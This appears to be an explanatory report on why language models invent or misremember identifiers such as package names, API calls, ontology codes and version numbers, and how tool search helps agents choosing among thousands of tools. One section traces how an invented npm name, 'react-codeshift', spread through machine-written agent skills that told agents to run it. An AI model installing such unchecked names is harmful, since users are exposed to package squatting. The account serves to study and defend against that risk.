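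In a related result, repetition in the training data matters more than the number of facts. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Package names are less arbitrary than birthdays, so this bound does not apply to them directly. But if rare mentions are the main cause of errors, a registry could double in size with little effect on the error rate, provided nobody writes about or asks for the new packages.

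## Which kinds of names do models get wrong most often?

Models make the most mistakes with names that rarely appear in text, and with names that contain an arbitrary part, such as a number or an owner's nickname. Even a common thing can have a rare name. For example, doctors often write "MCV", the abbreviation for a routine blood measurement, but hardly ever write its catalogue code.

### Rare names

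An API (application programming interface) is a set of functions that one program offers to others. For example, Python code can delete files from Microsoft's cloud storage by calling `delete_blobs` and passing it the files to remove. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a test of 622 tasks that each require a call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. Each prompt stopped just before the call, and the model had to write it. A call counted as valid if it used the right function and its arguments fitted the official documentation.

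The researchers also counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code.

| Model | Valid calls, over 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.0% | 22.7% | 5.2% |

Every model did far worse on rare functions than on common ones. Model size made less difference on common functions than on the others. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder beat the 1.3-billion-parameter version by 11 percentage points on common functions, 47 on the middle group and 30 on rare ones. StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2, so the counts directly reflect StarCoder2's training data, but they are only a proxy for GPT-4o's.

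These failures include real functions that were wrong for the task and right functions with wrong arguments, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often models invent names. In another test with the small StarCoder2-3B, adding the correct function's name to the prompt raised the share of valid calls from 42% to only 53%. Adding the function's list of arguments as well raised it to 87%, which suggests that this model had more trouble with arguments than with names.

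A later test of web APIs, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), found a similar pattern. Open-weight models wrote 13% of calls correctly on synthetic tasks and 47% on tasks from real projects. The study attributes the difference to real projects using popular APIs, though the tasks may also differ in other ways. Models also invented more when the test specified the endpoint (the web address a call goes to). The suggested reason is that a model with a free choice picks an endpoint it knows, which may be wrong for the task but probably exists.

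### New projects and their owners

An address on GitHub, the code-sharing site, combines the owner's account and the project's name, as in `camelot-dev/camelot`. Users usually ask for a project by name, but the owner can be a company, a team or one person's nickname, so the model has to recall it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that six models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about ten trending projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9% of answers about five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. If a project is newer than the model's training data, the model has never seen the owner and project together and can only guess.

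### Blends of two real names

Software names follow conventions, such as putting the framework first and the function second. These conventions help a model guess real names, but they also lead it to invent convincing names for packages that nobody has published. For example, the invented name `react-codeshift` resembles the real packages `jscodeshift`, which runs scripts that rewrite code, and `react-codemod`, a set of such scripts for the web framework React.

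Models can easily produce such blends because they write one token at a time. After `react-code`, the ending "mod" gives a real package, but "shift" is also plausible because text about rewriting code often mentions `jscodeshift`. The blend, `react-codeshift`, is five single-character edits from `react-codemod` and six from `jscodeshift`, so a filter for misspellings would probably miss it.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, published by the security company Aikido, Eriksen traced the name `react-codeshift` to a single change to a public repository on October 17, 2025. The change added 47 machine-written skills, at least two of which told agents to run `react-codeshift`. By January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered the name with a harmless package, 237 repositories contained it. All of them traced back to the first one, so the name had been invented once and then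 copied. About 100 of the repositories were direct copies, and one user had put the file into more than 30 of their own projects.

After the first day, the package had one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, but download counts don't show who is downloading.

Copying also makes frequency a less reliable sign that a name is real. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code written by language models, found that module names occurring in hundreds of code samples were never invented, and that each invented name occurred fewer than 50 times. Judged by frequency, an invented name found in 237 repositories would look real, and models trained on those repositories may learn it as a real name.

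### Codes that carry no meaning

Biologists can identify a human protein by its gene symbol or by its number in the protein database UniProt. The gene symbol TP53, for example, abbreviates "tumor protein p53", while the same protein's UniProt number, P04637, has no visible connection to the name. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) asked GPT-4 for both identifiers for nearly 4,000 proteins. They also tested it on codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms, and the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do and where in the cell their products act. To estimate how familiar each identifier was, they counted its appearances in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

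| Identifier | Example | Average appearances | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology code | HP:0001250 (seizure) | 1 | 8% |
| Gene Ontology code | GO:0005634 (nucleus) | 17 | 33% |
| UniProt number | P04637 | 29 | 46% |
| Gene symbol | TP53 | 11,366 | 95% |

Accuracy correlated much more strongly with how often a code appeared (0.33) than with how often the term it stands for appeared (0.03). Terms in the phenotype catalogue appeared 22,255 times on average, but their codes appeared only once.

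The same distinction helps explain a result from newer models. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to label hospital notes with codes from SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms. The models were almost as likely to invent codes for common conditions as for rare ones (the correlation was −0.04). The phrases that led to the most invented codes were mainly routine blood-test abbreviations such as MCV. This doesn't necessarily contradict the effect of rarity, because the researchers measured how often each concept came up in hospital notes, which is a poor guide to how often people write its code.

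Gene symbols are both more readable and far more common than the other identifiers, so the table can't show which property helps. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, tried to separate the two by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 pairs of each kind and testing it on pairs left out of training. With Gene Ontology codes, training corrected 77% of the pairs used in training but only 0.7% of the others. With gene symbols, it corrected 7.0% of the pairs left out, but the model also got 4.6% wrong that it had previously got right. Readable symbols do seem to help a model answer some pairs it wasn't trained on, but the net gain was only 2.4 percentage points.

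*ALIAS* (2026) found no benefit from readability in a different task, writing formal descriptions of software in the language TLA+. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct in 30.1% of attempts with the original names, 20.0% with meaningful new names, and 19.7% with random ones. The model therefore seems to have benefited from familiarity with the published names rather than from their meaning. The test graded whole descriptions, so it is only indirect evidence about errors in single names.

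When a model gives the wrong code for a term, that code often belongs to another term. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, asked GPT-4 for the code of every term in the Gene Ontology. It got 13% right. Only about 8% of its wrong answers were invented codes. The rest were real codes for other terms, so checking whether each code exists would not have caught them. GPT-4 gave 12,308 distinct codes for 42,854 terms, so it must have reused codes it had learned.

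### Copying long identifiers

Agents often don't need to recall an identifier because a tool has just returned it, but they still have to copy it correctly. Many databases label records with UUIDs, random strings of 32 letters and digits plus hyphens. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, guidance from September 2025, advises developers to replace UUIDs with meaningful names or even numbers counted from zero. Anthropic reports that this significantly reduced hallucinations when Claude retrieved information, but gives no figures.

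A number counted from zero has no more meaning than a UUID, so its advantage is probably that it is shorter. If a UUID takes 20 tokens and the model copies each token correctly with a probability of 0.999, it will get about one UUID in 50 wrong, compared with one in 1,000 for one-token numbers.

Mistakes in short numbers are also harder to catch. A UUID with one wrong character will almost certainly match no record, so the tool will return an error. But if ten records are numbered 0 to 9, any wrong digit selects a real record. For an action such as deleting a customer's account, the tool could require both the number and the customer's name and refuse if they don't match.

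### Check digits

A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the others, which lets software detect many wrong numbers without looking them up. In a 13-digit book number (ISBN), the digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, and the last digit is chosen so that the results add up to a multiple of ten. For 978030640615, the first 12 digits give 93, so the last digit must be 7. If any single digit is changed, the total is no longer a multiple of ten. A number with random digits still has a one-in-ten chance of passing.

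SNOMED CT codes also end in a check digit. Born and colleagues found that, without a search of the catalogue, three models invented 11% to 19% of the codes they gave, or 19% to 55% when each distinct code is counted once. Between 96% and 99% of the distinct invented codes could be detected because they broke the catalogue's format rules, mostly because of the check digit. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, but they identified invented codes by comparing them with the official release, which leaves little room for bias.

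Random digits would have failed only about 90% of the time. The actual figure may be higher because the models often changed a single digit of a real code, an error that a check digit is designed to catch. GPT-5.2 also sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a different catalogue with its own format.

A check digit can't detect when a model gives a real code for the wrong condition. It also can't detect retired codes, which made up about 4% of the distinct codes the models gave, because a code keeps its check digit after it is retired.

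### Version numbers

Developers often specify an exact version of a package, as in `cryptography==41.0.3`. Version numbers follow such a regular pattern that a nonexistent one looks real. If a project goes from 2.3.1 straight to 2.4.0, for example, 2.3.2 still looks like a valid version even though it was never released.

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow. When the prompt asked for a version number beside each imported package, the code and its versions passed the compatibility checks in 20% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Most failures happened during installation. They don't show how often models invent versions, because a real but old release can also fail to install on a recent version of Python. The models also favoured old releases, typically from 9 to 31 months before their training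 data ended. Frequency probably matters here too, because more text exists about older releases.

Versions that install can still be unsafe. In 37% to 56% of tasks for which a model gave versions, at least one version had a publicly known security flaw. Version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, for example, has seven known flaws but installs normally, whereas an invented version would stop the installation with an error.

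Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing software packages, reported in *From Guesswork to Grounded* that 27.8% of 36,870 upgrades GPT-5 recommended were to versions that did not exist. Choosing an upgrade is hard because the right version is often newer than the model's training data. In Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, the rate fell from about one in four for older models to one in 16 for the best newer one. Over the same period, the share of answers recommending no change rose from about 17% to 33%.

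Sonatype's figures don't establish its conclusion that the newer models became more cautious rather than better informed. Invented versions fell by about 19 percentage points, and "no change" answers rose by 16. If each additional "no change" answer replaced an invented version, caution would explain most of the drop. If the additional answers instead replaced an even share of all the upgrades that models used to recommend, caution would explain only about 5 points of it.

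### What a registry's designer can change

A designer can add a check digit to numeric codes, or use the same name to install a package and to import it in code. Other choices involve a trade-off. Putting the owner's name in an address stops outsiders from claiming names under that owner, but it gives the model one more arbitrary part to recall.

Meaningless codes have the advantage that they can stay the same when the things they identify are renamed. *Cool URIs for FAIR Knowledge Graphs* (2024) suggests keeping such a code and adding a readable label to the web address of the page that describes the item. People who copy the address then put the name and the code side by side in new text, which could help future models. When Bombieri and colleagues sorted Gene Ontology terms into 50 groups by how many web pages contained both the term and its code, GPT-4's accuracy rose almost in step with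 the number of pages.

How often a code has been used probably explains some patterns that seem to come from its format. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) found that models did better with phenotype codes that had leading zeros. These codes have low numbers, so they may belong to older entries that people have cited more often. If so, adding zeros to new codes would not make models more accurate.

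The same study found that models almost always failed on terms that nobody used. According to *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), about 40% of phenotype terms and 54% of Gene Ontology terms never appear in the curated annotations that link such terms to diseases or genes. A better format can make errors in the terms' codes easier to detect, but a model still has to look up a meaningless code it has never seen.

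## What happens when an agent has hundreds or thousands of tools?

An agent seldom has to recall a tool's name, because the prompt usually lists the available tools. The typical mistakes are calling a listed tool that doesn't fit the request and calling no tool at all, and both become more common as the list grows. Searching the tools first and showing the model only a few candidates recovers much of the lost accuracy. But a call still fails if the model chooses the right tool and gives it a wrong argument, which in some catalogues happens more often than choosing the wrong tool.

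### How tools reach a model

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools, such as tools for working with GitHub or the messaging service Slack. The agent's software gets a list from each server with the name, description and parameter schema of every tool. The schema lists the tool's inputs, their types and which ones are required.

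The software places these definitions in the prompt with the user's request. The model writes a tool name and arguments (the values for the parameters), and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

Tool definitions use far more tokens than tool names. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes a setup of five servers and 58 tools whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything. The 35 GitHub tools average about 740 tokens each, and the 11 Slack tools about 1,900.

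Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, measured how many of Alibaba Cloud's tools fit into a prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, which accepts 200,000 tokens, had room for 125 tools, and Gemini 3 Flash, which accepts a million, had room for 774. Alibaba's security service alone has 921. The agent sends the tool definitions again at every step. A networking task with 60 tools took about ten steps, at roughly 93,000 tokens per step for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimated total cost was $1.00, even though the model could reuse its earlier processing of the definitions after the first step.

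### The Alibaba Cloud study

Li and colleagues built a gateway that searches for suitable tools on an agent's behalf, and Alibaba Cloud runs it commercially. Their July 2026 study tested it on up to 640 tools from ToolBench, a public benchmark based on real web services, and on up to 3,616 of Alibaba Cloud's own tools. The model, Qwen3.6-plus, either saw every tool or chose one of 15 that a search had returned.

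When the prompt listed every available ToolBench tool, the model's accuracy in choosing the right one fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. At 752 tools, the Alibaba list was too long for the prompt, so only the search methods could handle all 3,616 tools.

The researchers compared several kinds of search. Keyword search looks for words that appear in both the request and the tool's definition. Embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the closest match. The gateway runs both searches and favours tools that rank high in either set of results. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

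| Search over 3,616 tools | Right tool among the 15 | Model chose the right tool | Accuracy when the right tool was among the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and embeddings | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
| Embeddings alone | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| ToolLLM, a search model trained on ToolBench | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

The mixed search performed best because it found the right tool more often. The model was slightly worse at choosing from the mixed search's results, probably because that search also succeeded on harder requests, for which many tools look suitable. Keywords help with Alibaba's tools because their definitions are full of product names and technical terms that embeddings don't distinguish well. ToolBench's descriptions are more general, and there the mixed search found the right tool only slightly more often than embeddings alone, 97.5% against 95.5%.

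Search also saved time and money. In a test with a related model, listing 372 tools used about 506,000 tokens per request and took 56 seconds. Listing only the best 15 used 21,000 tokens and took 6 seconds.

In some failures with long lists, the model called no tool rather than the wrong one. The share of requests with no tool call rose from 8% to 19% as the researchers added Alibaba tools to the prompt.

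### How much harm each extra tool does

A simple calculation shows that the harm does not grow in proportion to the number of tools. Suppose that each wrong tool in the list has the same small probability p of misleading the model, independently of the others. With 15 tools, 14 of them wrong, the measured accuracy gives

(1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.924, so p ≈ 0.56%

With 640 tools, 639 of them wrong, the predicted accuracy is

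(1 − 0.0056)⁶³⁹ ≈ 0.03

The model should therefore have been correct about 3% of the time, but it was correct 78.2% of the time. Most of the added tools must have done much less harm than the calculation assumes.

A few confusable tools may cause most of the errors. If the correct tool had one lookalike in the catalogue for 28% of requests, and the model picked the lookalike in half of those cases, accuracy would fall by 14 points even if no other tool caused errors, which is about the size of the measured drop.

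However, two measurements can't establish this. The errors at 15 tools may have come mostly from unclear requests or poor descriptions, which would cause errors with a list of any length. In that case, each of the other 625 tools could mislead the model equally often, about once in 3,700 requests, and accuracy at 640 tools would still be 78.2%.

Li and colleagues' search results are evidence against lookalikes as the main cause of errors on ToolBench. A search for the 15 closest tools should remove hundreds of unrelated tools but keep most lookalikes, so if lookalikes caused most of the errors, the model should still make most of them. Yet when a search cut 480 ToolBench tools to a shortlist of 15, the search and the model's choice together were right 94.4% of the time, slightly better than when the model saw a full list of only 15 tools. Much of the harm from the long list therefore seems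 to have come from its length or from the number of unrelated tools. Order may also have helped, since a search normally puts the best match near the top.

### Number, similarity and length

Adding unrelated tools greatly reduced the accuracy of some older models. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) placed the right tool among randomly chosen ones and increased the list from 49 tools to 741. On the simplest set of requests, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 94% in the best case to about 75% in the worst, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 93% to about 20%. These scores also count wrong arguments and badly formatted calls as errors. Mistral Large became wordy with the longest lists and invented function names, which constrained decoding could have ruled out.

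This test increased the number of tools and the length of the prompt together, so it can't separate their effects. But Kate and colleagues also moved the correct tool to different positions in the same list of 741 tools. Depending on the position, BitAgent-8B, a small model built for calling tools, scored between 12% and 57%, and GPT-4o scored between 74% and 83%. The other tools were the same each time, so easily confused tools can't explain these differences.

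The number of tokens per tool also varies greatly. The 741 tools in *LongFuncEval* took up 120,000 tokens, while 120 of Alibaba's networking tools took up 166,000 for some Qwen models. The number of tools alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a list will be.

Even with a very short list, a model can choose less reliably when another tool resembles the request more closely than the right one does. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) pooled 370 functions from a public benchmark and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the five that a keyword search ranked highest for each request. When the search ranked the right function first, Claude chose it for 74 of 78 requests. When the search ranked it second to fifth, meaning at least one other function matched the request's words better, Claude chose it for only 14 of 23.

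Position may also explain part of that gap. Some of the errors may be harmless, since the pool includes both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. The benchmark counts only one of them as correct for a given request, although a user might be happy with either.

The test catalogue in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes near-duplicates that differ in ways that matter, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. It also includes related tools that do the wrong thing, such as `create_event` when the user wants to change an existing event, and correct tools that can be called too early, such as `update_event` before the agent knows which event to update.

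Near-duplicates can push the right tool out of the search results, or confuse the model if the right tool is still there. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) suggests this is why scientific agents did not reliably improve, and sometimes got worse, when their library grew from 100 tools to 500. The benchmark *ToolMATH* (2026) lets researchers vary the number of unneeded tools (5, 10, 20 or 50) separately from their similarity to the right ones (five levels).

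There is less evidence on the length of individual tool descriptions. Vaughan (2026) reports that in a study by Hasan and colleagues, fuller descriptions increased the number of steps agents took by 67% and made results worse in about 17% of cases. Shorter versions often worked just as reliably.

A tool definition's content may matter more than its length. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested how five models chose between tools with similar functions, changing one part of the definition at a time. The parameter schema had the largest effect, and models more often chose tools that listed their inputs as separate fields. They also chose a tool more often when its description explained the parameters. Names had less effect, often less than a tool's position in the list.

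### How many tools to show

When a search comes first, the agent can succeed only if the search finds the right tool and the model then chooses it:

success = recall at k × accuracy of choosing among the k

Recall at k is the share of requests for which the right tool is among the k candidates that the search returns. The second factor, accuracy of choice, is measured only on those requests. Recall can only rise as k grows, while accuracy of choice usually falls.

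| Test | Tools shown | Recall | Accuracy of choice | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud, 3,616 tools | 5 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 75.7% |
| | 15 | 98.2% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| | 50 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| Pooled benchmark, 370 tools | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| | 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The first three rows come from Li and colleagues. The other three come from Repantis and colleagues, who made Claude pick exactly one tool, so it could not choose wrongly when there was only one candidate.

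A drop in how accurately the model chooses tools doesn't prove that the extra tools confused it. Going from 5 Alibaba tools to 15 put the right tool in the list for another 11.8% of requests. These requests were harder, because the search had ranked the right tool sixth or lower. If the model chose correctly for just under half of them and changed none of its earlier choices, its average accuracy would fall by exactly the amount measured.

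When the list grew from 15 to 50 tools, by contrast, recall rose slightly but success fell by 1.4 points. Unless the difference is due to chance, the model must have got some requests wrong that it had got right with the shorter list. Such a small loss suggests that the choice between 15 and 50 matters more for cost than for accuracy. Showing too few tools is a worse mistake than showing too many, because the model can't choose the right tool if it isn't on the list.

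The best list length depends on how good the search is. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), an embedding search over 121 tools put the right tool first 92.1% of the time, so a longer list could help only a little. The keyword search in the 370-tool test put the right tool first only 65% of the time.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, proposed a measure of how much of a search's success is due to skill. A longer list is more likely to contain the right tool by luck alone, so their measure, bits-over-random, compares the search with a random selection of the same size:

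bits-over-random = log₂(observed success ÷ success expected by chance)

Here a search succeeds if its list includes at least one suitable tool. If one tool out of N is right, a random list of k tools contains it with probability k/N. Each additional bit doubles the ratio of the search's success rate to chance. In the 370-tool collection, a list of 20 tools included the right one for 87.5% of requests, compared with 5.4% by chance, which gives 4.0 bits. A list of 50 raised the success rate to 90.8%, but chance rose to 13.5%, leaving 2.7 bits.

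Repantis and colleagues used this measure to train a small program that decides, for each request, when to stop adding tools to the list. The program earned a higher reward for finding the right tool in a short list. Its lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one for 90.3% of requests, nearly as often as a fixed list of 50. In the later test with Claude, a version that showed 2.2 tools on average used fewer tokens than always showing five, but did slightly worse overall, by about two requests in 120.

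*The 99% Success Paradox* also applies the measure to the 58-tool setup that Anthropic described, assuming that four of the tools suit a given task. Five random tools would include at least one of the four 31% of the time, 20 would do so 83% of the time, and all 58 always would. Even a perfect search therefore scores zero bits if it returns everything. The paper presents this as the reason agents with long tool lists choose badly, but the measure describes the list rather than the model's choice from it. Qwen3.6-plus chose correctly 78.2% of the time when it saw all 640 ToolBench tools, a list that also scores zero bits.

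The paper's direct evidence of harm comes from tests with documents. When a model was given 100 documents instead of 10, its accuracy fell by 16 points with one search method and by 10 points with another. Each method was tested on 50 questions.

### Agents that search for themselves

A single search based on the user's request often misses tools that the task needs. A request to fix a broken app doesn't mention the tool that lists access permissions, even if permissions turn out to be the problem. An agent can instead search repeatedly as it learns more.

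*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated software company with 18,505 tools, nearly 17,000 of them for Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. The agent started with a function to search for tools, another to call them, and general abilities such as running code. The table shows average scores on 175 office and programming tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models either a web browser instead of the tools or a small set of tools sufficient for each task.

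| Model | Browser | Own search | Tools supplied | Share of the supplied tools that own search found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 69.7% |
| o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 | 37.1 | 46.8 | 44.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 | 32.8% |

Using the task's text as the search query found only 16.2% of the supplied tools, even with 20 results per task. All six models did much better when they wrote their own queries. For example, when GPT-5 found a tool for sending a message that required a username, it searched for another tool to look one up. GPT-4.1 often searched for the missing tool only after a call had failed.

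When GPT-5 had to search for tools itself, it came within about two points of its score with the tools supplied, even though it found fewer than 60% of them. Many tasks have more than one solution, so a tool outside the supplied set can also work. Recall against a fixed list therefore understates how well an agent searches.

Finding the right tools was also not GPT-4.1's main difficulty. The researchers examined tasks that it completed when given the tools but failed when it had to search for them. In half of these tasks, it found the right tools but ignored part of the instructions, for instance by deleting only some of the repositories it should have. In another third, it was misled by a tool that only looked relevant, such as one that posts to a channel when the task called for a private message.

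On Azure, the best models completed nine of ten simple tasks, such as deleting a particular resource, but no model completed more than one of seven complex ones. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues attribute these failures largely to poor problem-solving. The models assumed the most common cause of a fault without checking it, and gave up after trying one fix. GPT-5 also deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which can't be undone. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

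Finding every necessary tool by searching is especially hard when a task needs a chain of them. To attach a routing table on Alibaba Cloud, for example, an agent must first create a network, then a subnet and the table itself. Li and colleagues tested whether agents could find every tool in such chains among the 3,616 tools. A single search found the complete chain for 24.5% of requests. Letting a model search again for missing tools raised this to 56.1%. With repeated searches, the success rate was 92.5% for chains of two tools, 30.5% for chains of four and zero for longer ones.

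The gateway avoids the problem by working out the chains in advance. It uses the parameter schemas, which show when one tool produces an input that another needs. It found every chain, but that is less impressive if, as seems likely, the researchers used the same schemas to define the correct chains.

### Tool search from Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now offer tool search on their developer platforms. With Anthropic's version, a developer marks the tools that should stay out of the starting prompt, and Claude starts with only the search function and any unmarked tools. When Claude searches, the platform adds the full definitions of the matching tools, usually three to five. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the starting prompt from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

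Anthropic also reported that search raised accuracy on its internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less, partly because it had less room to improve. Opus 4.5 without search still did better than Opus 4 with search, so better models also reduce the problem. Anthropic recommends always keeping the three to five most-used tools in the prompt, and says that search helps less when there are fewer than ten tools.

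OpenAI's developer guide *Tool search* describes a similar feature for GPT-5.4 and later models, and includes an example with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI adds newly found tool definitions to the end of the prompt, so the model can reuse its processing of everything before them. The search can run on OpenAI's servers or in the developer's application. Running it in the application is useful when the available tools depend on who is asking.

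According to VentureBeat, OpenAI found that tool search reduced GPT-5.4's token use by 47% on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. The saving in Anthropic's example is larger, but it covers only the prompt before work begins, whereas OpenAI's figure covers all the tokens that a task used.

### The right tool with the wrong argument

To make a successful call, a model must choose the right tool and fill in its parameters correctly, for example with a date in the right format or the correct customer number. In *TheMCPCompany*, the share of tool calls that failed ranged from 8% for GPT-5 to 30% for GPT-4.1.

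Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *JTPRO*, measured how often a model chose the right tool separately from how often it got everything right. On 124 business tools with complicated parameters, GPT-5 chose the right tool about 94% of the time, but only about 70% of its calls were correct in every detail. On a harder test with 1,138 tools, where most requests needed three tools at once, it scored 84.5% for choosing tools and 28.8% for complete success.

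A method called JTPRO rewrites tool definitions automatically. It runs an agent on example requests with known answers and collects the agent's mistakes, such as confusing two tools or omitting an argument. A language model then proposes edits to the agent's general instructions and to the definitions involved, and JTPRO keeps the edits that improve results on separate examples. It moves rules that apply to many tools, such as how to write dates, into the general instructions so that the definitions don't have to repeat them.

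With 1,000 tools from another benchmark, JTPRO raised GPT-5's accuracy in choosing tools from 67.7% to 78.7%, and its rate of complete success from 62.4% to 73.6%. In the 500-tool version, JTPRO changed only 55 descriptions, which supports the view that a minority of easily confused tools causes many of the errors on this benchmark. Accuracy had fallen as the catalogue grew, even though the model was shown only the 20 best search results.

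Some of the improvement may not carry over to other catalogues. One edit was an instruction to use `get_countries_list` for questions about investing and `get_all_countries` for everything else. The names don't suggest that distinction, so JTPRO may partly have learned the benchmark's answer key. The method also needs example requests with correct answers, which a company connecting to a new service may not have.

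Adding examples to a tool's definition can help without any rewriting. Anthropic lets developers attach sample calls, which can show, for instance, that dates take the form 2024-11-06 and that user IDs begin with "USR-". In Anthropic's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Each example makes the definition longer, but with tool search the model reads a definition only when it needs that tool.

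## Does searching the registry first stop invented names?

Searching the registry first removes most invented names, but it doesn't ensure the model names the right entry. When Yuan and colleagues gave four models the ten closest skills from an index of real ones, the average share of distinct names that were invented fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. But no model named the right skill for more than about one prompt in six.

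### Twelve systems, most with web search

Yuan and colleagues first tested four models on their own and eight agents, all without a registry search. Eleven of the 12 systems could search the web, and the researchers instructed them to do so before recommending a skill. The researchers also confirmed that each search tool worked by asking for a current news item. The twelfth system, Claude Opus 4.7, had no web search because its training data was recent enough to cover the standard for skills.

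The researchers looked up each name in the skill registries and, if necessary, on GitHub, ignoring differences in capitalization and hyphens. The rates below are per distinct name. OpenClaw and OpenCode are agent programs that can run different models.

| System | Distinct names | Invented | Prompts with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,039 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,602 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
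| GLM-4.5-Air | 5,771 | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no search | 2,051 | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 234 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3,770 | 29.2% | 76.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini | 4,677 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini | 1,231 | 23.3% | 92.2% |
| OpenCode, Ministral-3 8B | 4,830 | 62.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenCode, Granite 3.3 8B | 4,874 | 55.3% | 69.0% |
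| OpenCode, Qwen 3.5 9B | 4,551 | 37.8% | 80.0% |
| OpenCode, Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 4,389 | 27.5% | 69.3% |

The average rate was 43.1% for questions from developer forums, which often have no matching skill, and 29.4% for prompts based on a real skill's description.

### Why web search did not solve it

Many invented names were phrases for a capability, such as `file-system-operations`, or names of well-known products, such as `visual-studio-code`. A web search finds many pages about either, but none shows that anyone has published a skill with that name. A registry lookup shows whether the skill exists because it returns either a matching record or nothing.

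The search has to use the right registry, though. Of 5,669 invented skill names checked against PyPI and npm, 851 (15%) matched real software packages.

The study can't show how much web search helped, because no model ran both with and without it. GPT-5.4-mini invented names at a rate of only 6.5%, which suggests that search can help some models. Yuan and colleagues attribute that low rate mainly to the model often giving no name at all, but GLM-4.5-Air and Claude Opus 4.7 gave no name about as often and invented far more. GPT-5.4-mini also did much worse inside OpenClaw and OpenCode, which used a different search program, so the search tool or the agent's instructions may matter a lot.

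### The retrieval test, step by step

The researchers then tried retrieval grounding on 2,000 of the prompts with the four open-weight models:

1. They built an index of real skills by turning each name, and its description if they had one, into a list of numbers, or vector, as in other embedding searches.
2. For each prompt, they computed a vector in the same way and fetched the ten skills with the closest vectors.
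3. They put those ten names at the top of the prompt and told the model to recommend only from them.

| Model | Invented, per distinct name | Prompts with no answer | Right skill named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% → 1.6% | 81.9% → 74.2% | 1.7% → 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% → 10.0% | 70.2% → 63.0% | 2.2% → 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% → 0.9% | 77.0% → 76.2% | 16.5% → 10.0% |
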